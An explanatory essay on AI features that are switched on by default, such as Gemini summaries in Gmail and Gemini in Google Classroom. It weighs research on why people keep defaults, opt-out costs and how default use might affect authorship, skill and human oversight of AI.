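# AI features that are on by default: their effect on authorship, judgment, skill and oversight

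## Defaults, delegation and the argument in five steps

A person opens a long email thread in Gmail. Although they asked for neither, Gmail shows a summary written by Gemini, Google's AI model, above the messages and a suggested reply below them that takes one click to use.

Email programs, search engines, word processors and code editors now ship with AI features switched on. When Google (2026) extended the summaries and a drafting tool to school and work accounts in November 2026, it told users that the features would be on by default and that they could turn them off. Google describes the features as an assistant "removing the friction of manual sorting and drafting". One worry is that people who leave the defaults unchanged let AI do more of their writing and deciding than they otherwise would, and in time lose the skills they need to check its work. This worry depends on several separate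 claims about how people behave, some much more plausible than others.

### What counts as a default

A default is the setting that applies when a user makes no choice. For example, a new phone uses the factory ringtone until its owner picks another. An opt-in feature is off until the user turns it on, such as an AI rewriting tool that a word processor lists in its settings with the box unchecked. An opt-out feature is on until the user turns it off, as the Gmail summaries are. An active-choice design preselects nothing and requires the user to choose. For example, a setup screen might ask whether the user wants AI summaries and not continue until the user answers yes or no.

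Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar, describes a milder version in *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (2014). In what he calls simplified active choosing, people can state a preference or say they would rather have the default. He also points out that active choice never fully removes defaults, because a designer must still decide what happens to someone who refuses to answer. On the setup screen above, that person cannot use the program.

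Users can opt out of a default but not a mandate. Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, illustrates the difference with employment law. If a contract does not say whether an employer needs a good reason to fire someone, the law can supply a term, and the two sides can agree to a different one. But no employee can opt out of the ban on racial discrimination. Software has both kinds of rule. According to *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025), a catalogue of interface changes that promote AI, the exercise app Strava added AI comments to users' activities with no way to turn them off. The paper classifies this as AI use imposed "by default", but it is closer to a mandate because users cannot opt out.

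The harder it is to opt out of a default, or the more a user loses by doing so, the more the default resembles a mandate. Sunstein's claim that defaults preserve freedom of choice assumes that people can switch easily and lose almost nothing. But leaving a default can take time and attention, and the user may lose other functions they wanted to keep.

Unlike a default, an advertisement promotes a feature without running it. Beignon and colleagues describe a pop-up that invites people who open Adobe Photoshop to explore generative AI. Someone who closes the pop-up has been interrupted, but the AI has produced nothing, whereas someone who ignores a default-on summary still gets the summary. A recommendation is a stated opinion that an option is a good one, such as a colleague's advice to try the drafting tool. A default contains no such statement, although Sunstein notes that people often read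 one into it because they suppose that somebody sensible picked the setting for a reason. Companies tend to use all of these together, so when use rises after a launch, it is hard to tell whether the default or an advertisement caused it.

Features that are on by default also differ in whether they wait for a request. Gmail's drafting tool produces text only after the user types an instruction, while Gmail's summaries appear automatically. In *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, the technology journalist Megan Ellis (2026) recounts thinking she could ignore Gemini by never prompting it, then finding that it summarised her mail anyway. Suggestions can also appear inside the text that a person is writing, before the person has finished a thought. These inline suggestions are the most plausible way for a default setting to change what somebody writes, because the user sees the AI's wording without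 having decided to consult it.

### Delegation, authorship and judgment

Delegation means letting the AI do part of a task that the user would otherwise do, such as drafting the thank-you note after a job interview. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use a narrower definition in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, where a person delegates when they carry an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives, or little thought of their own. Stopping a drug because of what a chatbot said about its side effects might qualify, but just asking about them would not necessarily do so. A count of people who "use AI for health" would include both cases, so the broad definition can make the narrower kind of delegation seem more common than anyone has shown it to be.

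A person may hand over authorship, judgment or both. Authorship has three parts: originating a text, controlling its wording, and answering for it. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, which announces its one-click replies, gives the example of an aunt who writes to ask whether she should bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Gmail drafts an answer in the user's style for the user to refine and approve. The user did not originate the reply, but still answers for it and controls its wording if they edit it.

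Judgment means forming one's own view of what is true or what to do, and weighing advice against it. In the aunt's case, that means deciding whether one wants cake. When an AI drafts a reply accepting the cake, it suggests a decision as well as the wording, so a feature sold as a writing aid can affect judgment too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, includes a rating scale that covers handing over both decisions and wording. One sign is that a user repeatedly asks the AI what to do rather than how to think about the choice. Another is AI text that represents the user, such as a dating profile or a personal message, written without substantive input from them. The scale gives weight to matters of values, identity and major life decisions, so a decision about cake would presumably score low.

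None of this is a mistake in itself, but overreliance is. It means accepting AI output that is wrong or worse than one's own answer, as when someone turns up on the wrong day because a summary garbled the date. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026), a paper on the design of generative systems, also describes the opposite error, refusing help that would have improved one's work. Having a feature on by default might make such refusals less common but overreliance more common. Reliance also differs from trust. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour that it influences. Someone in a hurry, for example, may accept a draft they do not much trust.

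Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A translator who has spent years correcting machine drafts may find that translating from a blank page has become slow and difficult. A student who used the machine from the first lesson has no skill to lose, which is called never-skilling. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe deskilling as gradual and partial, and distinguish it from simply passing mental work to a tool. An adult who already understands arithmetic can use a calculator with little or no harm.

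### The argument

With these terms in place, the worry becomes an argument in five steps.

1. People tend to keep defaults.
2. People therefore use AI more when it is on by default than they would use the same AI if it started off.
3. That use moves authorship and judgment from the person to the AI.
4. People who hand over the work lose the skill that the work exercised, or never gain it.
5. With less skill and a habit of accepting, they oversee the AI in name only.

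In the last step, meaningful human oversight means review by a person who has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. An editor who knows the subject and can hold back an article meets this standard, but a clerk who must approve 300 letters in an hour doesn't have the time to, however carefully the procedure describes the clerk's role. Email has the same problem on a smaller scale. ITPro's *Google is overhauling Gmail with new Gemini AI features* raises the prospect of AI both reading and answering messages while people only glance at them and tap.

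Beignon and colleagues argue that companies place and present AI features so as to maximise their use, which is roughly the second step plus a motive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for the fourth and fifth steps in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They contend that extended use of AI weakens the capacities that oversight requires, and they also point to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. But their subject is AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, and their reasoning doesn't depend on the agent being on by default. A programmer who sought out an agent could lose skill in the same way, in which case steps 4 and 5 would be true but the default would not be the cause.

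Each step can also be true while the next one is false. People may leave the summaries on but scroll past them, so the setting sticks and use does not rise. They may use the AI often, but only to find errors in letters they have already written, and so keep both authorship and judgment. They may hand over work that exercised no skill worth having, or keep their skills up through other work. And a person who can no longer write a program unaided may still be able to tell whether it does what they wanted, particularly with good tests and a second reviewer. Even if each step has an 80 percent chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 percent.

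### The rival view

A much simpler explanation is that people keep these features because they help. A busy person with a 40-message thread wants a summary, and the default only saves them the trouble of finding the menu. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Google's internal data, 70 percent of the business users who used the company's "Help Me Write" tool took the suggestion. This is weak evidence about defaults because the tool writes only when asked, so the figure leaves out everyone who never wanted a draft. It does suggest that many people who ask for the help find it usable.

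Sunstein provides the best theoretical support. Choosing takes time, and many people would prefer that someone else settle an unfamiliar technical question. An institution that makes them choose anyway, because choosing is good for them, is being paternalistic. In *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), he concludes that whether to set a default or require an active choice depends largely on the costs of decisions and the costs of errors. For an email summary, both may be small. Missing a detail in a thread about lunch does little harm, and answering one question at setup takes little effort, though answering a hundred would take much more.

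Sunstein's case depends on defaults being set by people who are informed and trustworthy, but a company that wants to justify a higher subscription price has its own reasons for wanting people to use AI features. He also gives weight to learning and to developing one's own preferences. Both favour active choice, and both are at stake in steps 3 and 4.

Much of the disagreement depends on Sunstein's distinction between choosing not to choose and simply not choosing. A user who considers the summaries and decides to leave the matter to Google has the same settings as one who never thinks about it, so a high rate of people keeping the feature does not show which explanation is right. A better test would start some people with the feature on and others with it off, and tell both groups what it does and how to switch. If usefulness explains the behaviour, the two groups should end up with similar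 settings. If they stay far apart, the starting setting explains some of the behaviour. Both groups need the information because the "off" group might otherwise leave the feature off out of ignorance, which the usefulness explanation already allows for.

Even if the rival view were clearly right about the first two steps, the later ones would remain open, because people can enjoy a feature, benefit from it today and still get worse at the task. A loss of authorship also does not show that anyone is worse off overall. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional. Whether those people are worse off depends on what they would have done without it.

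### Three effects that are easy to confuse

If students who write with AI do worse on a later test without it, that result could be evidence about three different effects. The effect of having AI is the difference between people who have the tool and people who don't. The effect of how people use it is a difference among those who have it, for example between students who ask for a finished essay and students who ask for criticism of their own. The effect of the default is the difference between people who start with the tool on and people who start with it off, when both groups can use it and are free to change the setting.

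The effect of turning an AI feature on by default can be much smaller than the effect of using it. Suppose 80 of every 100 people use a writing aid when it starts on and 50 use it when it starts off, and that using it lowers a person's score on a later test by 10 points. The default then lowers the average score by 3 points, because it changes what only 30 people in 100 do. In general, the effect of the default equals the change in the share of people using the AI, multiplied by the effect of use on the people whose behaviour changed.

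Those 30 may differ from the rest because they did not care enough to switch in either direction. They might look at the suggestions only occasionally and lose less than 10 points, or they might accept whatever appears and lose more. The rule also assumes that the default matters only because it changes whether people use the AI. If it also changes how they use it, by showing text to people who would otherwise have asked a question, the simple multiplication no longer works.

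Most research measures the first two effects. The studies of thinking and skill that Chalkidis and Søgaard review compare people with and without access to AI, doctors before and after exposure to it, or passive users with engaged ones. As they describe these studies, none varies the starting setting while leaving people free to change it. The reason is partly practical. An experimenter who tells participants to use a tool removes the choice through which a default operates. Studying the default requires a working product, a setting that researchers can assign at random, and enough time for users to get round to switching, and the companies that sell the products control all three.

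Surveys do not fill the gap. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that most studies of people seeking advice from AI examine intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use rather than observed reliance in consequential decisions. A respondent who reports using AI every day may have sought it out or may have found it already turned on in their email.

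## Why people keep defaults

For more than twenty years, researchers have tested whether people tend to keep defaults. Their studies cover pensions, organ donation, insurance and taxi tips, and don't involve AI. The researchers agree that a default can change what people end up with, but disagree about how large the effect usually is and why it occurs.

### Pensions and organ donors

In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea compared employees who joined a large American company before and after it changed its retirement plan. New employees originally had to sign up, but after the change the company enrolled them unless they declined. About 50 percent joined the plan under the old rule and 86 percent under the new one, according to a summary of the study in *The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021). Madrian and Shea did not assign employees at random, but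 differences between one year's recruits and the next are unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points.

The default looks weaker when measured by how much people saved. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) reports that about 60 percent of employees moved away from a default of saving nothing, and a similar share from the usual automatic rate of 3 percent. Employees can stay in the plan and still change the rate, so they may keep one part of a default and discard another.

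In a well-known 2003 study of organ donation, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. Among those told they would be donors unless they changed that status, 82 percent agreed to donate, compared with 42 percent of those told they would not be donors unless they changed it. Among those who had to choose with nothing preselected, 79 percent agreed. Participants could change their status with one click, so physical effort explains little of the gap. People who had to choose agreed almost as often as people who started as donors, so the opt-in default moved people away from what they chose when asked. With AI features too, comparing "on" and "off" defaults isn't enough to tell which setting is further from what people want.

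Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent to organ donation across European countries. In Germany, where people had to opt in, 12 percent counted as consenting, compared with 99.98 percent in Austria, where they had to opt out. But consent doesn't guarantee a transplant, because families can object and hospitals need the staff and equipment. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein found that an opt-out default raised actual donations only from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many and recommends investment in the health services that procure organs. An AI feature could likewise be on in 99 percent of accounts but rarely used.

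### Effort, endorsement and endowment

Researchers usually propose three reasons people keep defaults, and the simplest is effort. Changing a default means finding a menu, filling in a form or thinking the choice through, and keeping it requires none of this.

Endorsement, which Sunstein noted, is the tendency to read the default as advice. It only works if people trust whoever set the default. White and colleagues cite a study by Brown and Krishna of default settings for products such as keyboards and computers. In that study, the defaults had the reverse effect on sceptical consumers. Someone who thinks a company turned on an AI feature to justify a price rise might react the same way.

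Endowment means that people treat the default as something they already have, so leaving it feels like a loss. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Turning off email summaries, for example, feels like giving something up to someone who has always had them. The default can also affect which considerations come to mind. In seven experiments in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, consumers focused on the reasons for choosing the default. Telling them about the default changed how fair they thought it was but did not weaken its effect. Asking them to state a preference for one option or the other did weaken it.

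These causes need different remedies. An easier off switch should help people who keep a default because changing it takes effort, but it would do little for people who keep it because they take it as expert advice.

### How large the effect is

In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where *d* is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. If half of people would choose an option that isn't the default, an effect of that size would mean roughly three quarters choose it when it is.

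The studies' results varied enormously. Most found a positive effect, several found no significant effect, and two found that the default backfired. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and smaller ones on environmental choices. Their effects were also larger when they worked through endorsement or endowment, while the ease of staying with the default made no detectable difference. But White and colleagues note that the characteristics Jachimowicz and colleagues examined together reduced the unexplained variation by only 6.7 percent.

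The average may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that doesn't. In 2022, researchers publicly disputed how much this bias affects studies of nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option available. Defaults are one kind of nudge. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects of many kinds of nudge and reported an average of 0.43 and a "moderate publication bias". Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that the bias was severe and that correcting for it cut the average to 0.04.

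Defaults belong to the category of "structure" nudges. For that category, the correction by Maier and colleagues reduced the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study with several results, the average rose to 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. So even the harshest critics did not find that defaults have no effect. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), another critique, names defaults as an exception to the claim in its title.

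Others objected to averaging such different studies. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) found that the largest effect on food choices came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. The researcher who ran that study told them that it involved no nudge. They also suggested that publication bias may make the effect of defaults look smaller, since researchers may not bother to test an effect that everyone already expects. This is possible, but they give no figure for how many such studies were never run.

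The corrections also assume that true effects are spread evenly around their average. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the estimates in the data are positive. To fit the assumed even spread, the models must infer many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. The same data would also fit a distribution in which most nudges have small effects, a few have large ones, and hardly any backfire, and the models cannot distinguish between the two possibilities. The blog calculates that the positive effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages are less informative than they seem, because the positive half of any widely spread set of effects has a positive average, even if nudges backfire as often as they work.

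Trials outside universities avoid much of this problem, because a government office can report every trial it runs. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) assembled 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest American "nudge units". The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the trials published in academic journals, but by only 1.4 points in those run by the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Their figures cover nudges of all kinds, so 1.4 points is not an estimate for defaults, but it is a good reason not to expect an effect of 0.68 from the next software update. A separate meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, puts the effect of defaults at 0.58 from 14 effects, with an interval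 from 0.17 to 1.00, which is wide enough to include both a minor influence and a very large one.

### Time to think

White and colleagues suspected that some of the variation comes from how long people take to decide. Defaults tended to work for taxi tips and forms at a licence office, where people decide quickly, but often failed in slower decisions. In one study of parents deciding whether to vaccinate their sons against human papillomavirus, 75 percent agreed to vaccination when the default was no vaccination, and only 52 percent when the default was vaccination.

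To test the idea, White and colleagues gave 122 people online a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity. The default was to donate for half of them and to keep the money for the other half. Three further experiments controlled how long people had to decide, in some cases allowing only two seconds. The default raised donations when people decided quickly but had little or no effect when they took longer. The last experiment was preregistered and used a nationally representative sample. Still, a decision about ten cents needs little thought, and two seconds may be too short for some people who want to change the answer. Two earlier studies, on light bulbs and hotel amenities, had found that decision time made no difference. White and colleagues reply that even the quick deciders in those studies took about 20 seconds or more.

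An insurance experiment addressed the same question by removing the reward for hurrying. In *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021) showed participants 10 squares from a grid of 100. Each colour except white stood for a loss, and participants chose which colours to insure before a computer drew one square at random. Some started with no insurance and others with full insurance. Participants who worked at their own pace spent about 16 seconds on each decision, and their starting contract strongly affected how much insurance they bought. Others had to stay on each screen for exactly 45 seconds, and the amount they bought did not differ significantly between the two defaults.

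With the timer, participants could not save time by skipping the thinking. The timer did not change what the default seemed to recommend or what participants started with, so endorsement and endowment cannot easily explain the result. This is evidence that effort, in particular mental effort, helps explain why people keep defaults, although Jachimowicz and colleagues had failed to detect a role for effort. People can keep a default to avoid thinking about the choice, even if they could turn it off with one click.

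People can keep a default without thinking about it even when they have plenty of time to decide. Many employees keep their default pension option although they have weeks to choose, but they may spend little of that time on the question. Similarly, a person can own a phone for three years without thinking about one of its settings for even ten seconds.

### The cost of finding out

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar divide the opt-out cost into two parts. Mechanical costs are the effort of making the change, and information costs are the effort of learning whether the change is a good idea. For a pension, ticking a box takes a moment, but choosing the right rate means estimating one's income and needs for the rest of one's life.

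Many scholars, including Sunstein, think people keep defaults partly because they lack information. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that a lack of information may instead lead people to opt out without knowing what they are giving up, which they call uninformed opt-out. Someone who finds the options too much work to research still has a guess about which is better, and will opt out if the guess favours it and opting out is easy. They call such defaults "slippery" and conclude that defaults stick when opting out takes a lot of effort, but not necessarily when researching the options does.

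Ignorance can lead people to keep a default AI feature or to turn it off. One user sees an alarming post about AI reading people's email and turns off the summaries, while another assumes they are harmless and keeps them. Neither finds out what happens to the data. Which kind of user is more common depends on what people already believe. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar themselves cite evidence for the usual view, that ignorance makes people keep defaults. In a study of employees in Afghanistan, employees became much more likely to leave a default savings rate after a financial consultation, apparently because they had stayed only for lack of knowledge.

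Companies can make a default easier or harder to leave. In *When Nudges Fail*, Willis examined an American rule that left customers without overdraft coverage on their current accounts unless they asked for it, and found that firms could systematically undermine the default. The law had set that default, and the banks wanted customers to leave it. A company that turns on its own AI feature wants users to keep it on, so it has no reason to make turning it off easier.

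### The taxi-tip model

*Defaults and Decisions*, by Kwabena Donkor of Stanford's business school, estimates how much someone must dislike a default before leaving it, using data from 8.6 million New York taxi rides. The payment screen offered tips of 20, 25 and 30 percent, and passengers could enter a different amount. Nearly half pressed 20 percent, and about 36 percent chose none of the three. The buttons are not strictly defaults, because a passenger has to press something, but passengers still have to decide, as they would with a default, whether a better outcome is worth the trouble.

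The model contains two costs. The deviation cost is the discomfort of giving a tip that differs from the one the passenger thinks right. The opt-out cost is the effort of overriding the buttons. A passenger opts out only if

opt-out cost < gain from opting out,

where the gain is how much better off the passenger would be with a tip of their own than with the best button, before counting the effort. Donkor estimated people's ideal tips from a survey of 402 people who knew the taxis, and allowed the opt-out cost to differ between passengers. The estimates in Donkor's *Online Appendix to Defaults and Decisions* (2026) imply an average opt-out cost of about 68 cents.

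On a $15 fare, a passenger who thinks 15 percent is the right tip saves 75 cents by tipping that instead of 20 percent. In the model, people also tip slightly less than they think is right, which raises the gain to about 90 cents. Under Donkor's estimates, about 73 percent of such passengers would opt out. For passengers who think 18 percent is right, the gain is about 45 cents, and 48 percent would opt out.

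A comparison between two payment companies supports this pattern. In 2010, one company's screens offered tips of 15, 20 and 25 percent, while the other's offered 20, 25 and 30. On fares of at least $15, 38 percent of passengers rejected the lower menu and 50 percent rejected the higher one. The higher menu raised the average tip only from 15.7 to 16.3 percent. It also did not seem to change what people thought was the right tip, since passengers who entered their own often chose about 15 percent when that button was missing. The model is less accurate for the 25 percent button, predicting that 4 percent of passengers would press it when 11 percent did, perhaps because some people like the middle option.

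Donkor finds that 84 percent of default adherence comes from the effort of opting out combined with discomfort about tipping too little. If opting out took no effort, passengers would enter the tip they preferred, and if they felt no discomfort, many would enter zero. The inequality also applies to AI features, but the 84 percent probably doesn't, because declining a suggested tip can save money. Someone indifferent to a free email summary gains nothing by removing it and may keep it even if turning it off takes a second.

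### A mild annoyance, ten times a day

An AI feature differs from a taxi ride because its user meets it again and again, whereas turning it off may take only one effort. An attentive user keeps the feature if

*n* × *l* × *D* ≤ *C*.

Here *n* is the number of times a day the feature appears, *l* is the loss each time, *D* is the number of days the user looks ahead, and *C* is the one-off effort of turning it off.

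The numbers in this example are invented. A summary appears ten times a day, and the user would give up two seconds to avoid it each time, a loss of 20 seconds a day. Finding the setting takes two minutes, so turning the feature off makes up for that time in six days. A user who leaves it on for a year loses 7,300 seconds, about two hours, to avoid spending two minutes. Those two minutes would deter a fully attentive user for a year only if the loss were about 0.03 seconds or less per summary, meaning the user barely minded the feature.

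So if people who mildly dislike the feature still have it on a year later, there is another reason. Turning it off may also remove functions they want, a loss that recurs every day rather than happening once. If those functions are worth 30 seconds a day, even an attentive user should put up with the summaries.

Users may also keep a default through inattention, since the inequality matters only on days when they think about the setting. If the chance of that is 1 in 500 on any given day, about 48 percent of users would still have the feature on after a year, even though all of them would be better off without it.

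Other users notice the setting but put off changing it. Suppose someone gives tomorrow's effort only 70 percent of the weight of today's. Changing the setting now takes 120 seconds. Waiting a day means 20 seconds of annoyance today plus tomorrow's effort, which counts as 84 seconds, for a total of 104. Waiting seems better today, and it will seem better tomorrow for the same reason. If each summary caused this person five seconds of annoyance instead of two, waiting would count as 134 seconds and they would change the setting at once. White and colleagues quote the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin making a similar point about retirement, which people put off preparing for unless a short delay is costly enough.

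Pension data suggest that inattention and delay do a lot to keep people on defaults. Goldin and Reck calculated how large the costs of opting out would have to be to explain why employees stay with default pension contributions. Their figures imply a total of about $2,000, since they put 6 to 9 percent of it at about $120 to $180. Filling in a form takes far less than $2,000 worth of effort. Goldin and Reck treat it as an open question how much of the total is a real cost to employees and how much is a mistake, but inattention and delay could plausibly explain a large part of it.

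### What to expect from AI features

A default should have a strong effect when people have weak preferences and switching it off takes effort, and a weak effect when they care. A novelist who hates seeing suggestions in a manuscript will turn them off, and a programmer who wants an AI assistant will turn it on. Someone with no view on email summaries will probably keep whatever setting the company chose. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on nudges, similarly reports that their influence depends on whether people already wanted the option.

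People probably turn off an unwanted feature sooner if it interrupts them than if it works in the background. A default pension contribution is easy to forget, but an AI summary that appears ten times a day reminds the user that it exists. When a feature is off by default, people get no such reminders, so some may never find one they would have liked.

The inequality includes only losses that the user notices. A clumsy suggestion is annoying immediately, but someone slowly losing the ability to write without suggestions may feel no annoyance, and so have little reason to turn them off.

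## Which AI features are on by default, and what it costs to turn them off

An AI feature can be on by default in four senses. A product may make the feature available, show its output unasked, fill in text before the user has written any, or act unless the user objects. These defaults differ in how much the user must do to keep AI out of the result.

### Four kinds of AI default

The mildest default only makes a feature available. The Firefox browser offers an AI chatbot in a sidebar, which writes nothing until someone asks it a question. Gmail's summaries appear without a request, but they don't change anything the user sends.

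When a user adds an image to a PDF, Firefox can also fill in a draft of the description that screen readers read aloud to blind people. The user can rewrite the draft, but starts from the AI's words instead of an empty box. Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox* lists these descriptions and the chatbot among the features users can block.

According to Google's help page, Google Calendar automatically adds flights it finds in a user's Gmail when the relevant setting is on. The user doesn't have to confirm them, so a wrong time stays wrong until somebody notices. Microsoft's code editor VS Code similarly listed Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as a co-author of programmers' work without asking them to confirm it.

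Some of these defaults take more from the user than others, as we can see from what happens when the user does nothing. A chatbot that is merely available produces nothing. A summary the user didn't ask for takes some attention and may be the first account of the thread they read. Text that the AI fills in goes out in the AI's words, so the user no longer originates it and controls the wording only by making an effort to change it. If a feature treats silence as acceptance, the AI's action takes effect even if nobody has read it, and the user is still responsible for the result.

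Errors from the same kind of default can do different amounts of harm. A wrong summary of a contract could do far more harm than a wrong calendar entry. The potential harm is greater when an AI agent can act unless the user objects, so an agent's permission settings matter more than most of the examples here.

### Gmail in November 2026

Gmail has no setting that turns off only Gemini. One way to turn it off in a web browser is to open the settings, choose "See all settings", scroll to "Smart features", untick a box and confirm, which takes four clicks. On a phone it takes about four taps. Someone who knows the steps could finish in under a minute, but the label on the box doesn't mention Gemini, so a user looking for that word could easily miss it.

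The bigger drawback is losing other features. Ellis found that unticking the box also stops Gmail from sorting mail into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, which it did long before Gemini existed. The user also loses Smart Compose, which suggests words while they write, Smart Reply, which offers short ready-made answers, and the cards that show travel, parcel and order details. Kyoto University's *What are smart features in Gmail?* also lists reminders about neglected emails, alerts for important ones and search suggestions among the features lost.

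A person who objects to AI writing would presumably be glad to lose two of these seven functions, Smart Compose and Smart Reply. The other five have little to do with writing, but a user who wants only to stop the summaries loses them as well. The Gemini icon stays in the inbox and returns an error message to anyone who tries to use it.

A second way to turn off Gemini probably disables fewer other features. Google divides its smart features into three settings: one for Gmail, Chat and Meet; one for Google Workspace (its whole set of office apps); and one for other Google products. It lists Smart Compose and the summary cards under the Gmail setting and Gemini under the Workspace setting, and states that changing one doesn't affect the other. Ellis reports that either method disables Gemini. By Google's description, a user who turns off only the Workspace setting should keep a sorted inbox.

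This route takes five clicks instead of four. The user loses the automatic calendar entries and also Gemini in the other Workspace apps, which is a drawback for someone who wants AI help with documents but not with email. The extra click hardly matters, but most people would have to read a long help page to learn which of two similarly named settings to change, a burden that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar call an information cost.

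The choice of route can decide whether opting out is worthwhile. The user in the earlier example loses 20 seconds a day to summaries, but the first route would also remove functions that save 30 seconds, leaving that user 10 seconds a day worse off. If the calendar entries save only five seconds a day, the second route leaves the same user 15 seconds a day better off. A user who knows only the first route could reasonably keep the summaries, even though the second is a few lines further down the same page.

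All three settings are off by default in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Japan, but on by default in the United States. For organisations in Europe and Japan, Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization* describes something close to active choice. If the administrator hasn't picked a setting, each user gets a pop-up asking them to decide. Gmail evidently works with these features off, so Google could make that the default elsewhere too.

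### Schools and Google Search

In schools, one administrator can set the default for thousands of students. Until August 2026, only students aged 18 and over could use Gemini inside Google Classroom, which many teachers use to run their courses. When Google (2026) opened the feature to all ages, it left the chatbot off in districts that had already turned it off. But districts that had given students access to Google's other Gemini tools got the new feature unless they opted out.

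Robbie Torney of the Youth AI Safety Institute objected that Google's rollout of Gemini to all students "defaults to adoption rather than permission" (Jiang, 2026, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*). Google replied that it had announced the change in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. That is a fair point about districts that saw the announcement, but the new principal of an Ohio high school learned of the change from a news story. Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, is off by default in school accounts, and an administrator has to turn it on for pupils aged 13 or over.

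On 3 November, Google announced that Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search will be "entirely off" for school pupils until administrators turn them on (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). Google plans to begin the change in the United States early in 2027 and then extend it worldwide, though *Google To Turn Off its AI Tools For School Children By Default* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) noted that the company had not set a date.

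AI thus becomes opt-in, but a school that refuses it also loses Google Search. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) quotes Google's head of education, Chris Phillips, who told the New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated." Google Search now includes AI Overviews, which are written summaries above the results, and AI Mode, which answers questions at length. Schools can't disable either one. They have reason to want to, because the features completed all 180 homework assignments that Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, tested them on.

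Schools can easily ignore an ordinary opt-in feature, but if a school does nothing under this plan, its pupils won't be able to use Google Search, and teachers will notice on the first morning. Most administrators will therefore have to decide one way or the other, which makes the plan resemble an active choice in which one answer carries a penalty.

The penalty is lighter if pupils can still search the web with another search engine. McNeal expects that some schools may reluctantly accept Google's terms. But the Los Angeles school district, which has half a million students, blocked the AI features in November, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). The district made no formal announcement, and the move surprised parents and students.

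*Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Google described the plan as "more choice, not less", since administrators would be able to turn on each product. It also reports that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who had banned generative AI for a year in the city's public schools through eighth grade, accused the company of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". The two statements are compatible, because schools gain control over whether pupils have Gemini but can't choose Search without AI, which many of them want.

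Outsiders can't easily judge whether Google could offer that combination. Microsoft's Bing can hide AI answers for a single search, so a large search engine can run without them. Maintaining a separate version for schools might still be expensive. José Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology, told Rogelberg that building AI into everything was surely reducing Google's internal costs.

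### New off switches

Several companies added ways to turn off AI during 2026, some much easier to use than others. In 2024, Bing had a setting that hid Copilot's answers. Microsoft later removed it and now offers a browser extension or a short code that users add to a search (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Touts Two Methods To Turn Off AI In Search*). Schwartz finds the removal "weird and maybe even suspicious", since most people would look on the settings page.

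The extension adds a single AI-off switch for all Bing searches to Chrome or Microsoft's browser, Edge. Installing it also makes Bing the browser's default search engine (Rijo, 2026, *Bing's AI-off switch for Chrome also makes Bing the default search engine*). This doesn't affect people who already use Bing for everything, but someone who normally searches with Google and occasionally wants Bing without AI has to accept Bing as the default. The Chrome version had six users in early June, when the extension was new.

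A user can get results without an AI answer by typing "-ai" at the end of a search, as in Microsoft's example "why is the sky blue -ai". The code requires no installation, but it works for only one search, so the user has to add it every time.

Adding "-ai" to a search is worthwhile only if remembering and typing it is less trouble than seeing the unwanted AI answer. The number of searches doesn't matter, because the user has to type the code every time. A permanent setting takes effort only once, so many small annoyances can add up to a good reason to find it. Suppose an AI answer wastes half a second of someone's time and the code takes one second. At ten searches a day, the answers waste about 30 minutes a year, but typing the code would take an hour. A permanent setting that took two minutes to find would save that person about 28 minutes in the first year.

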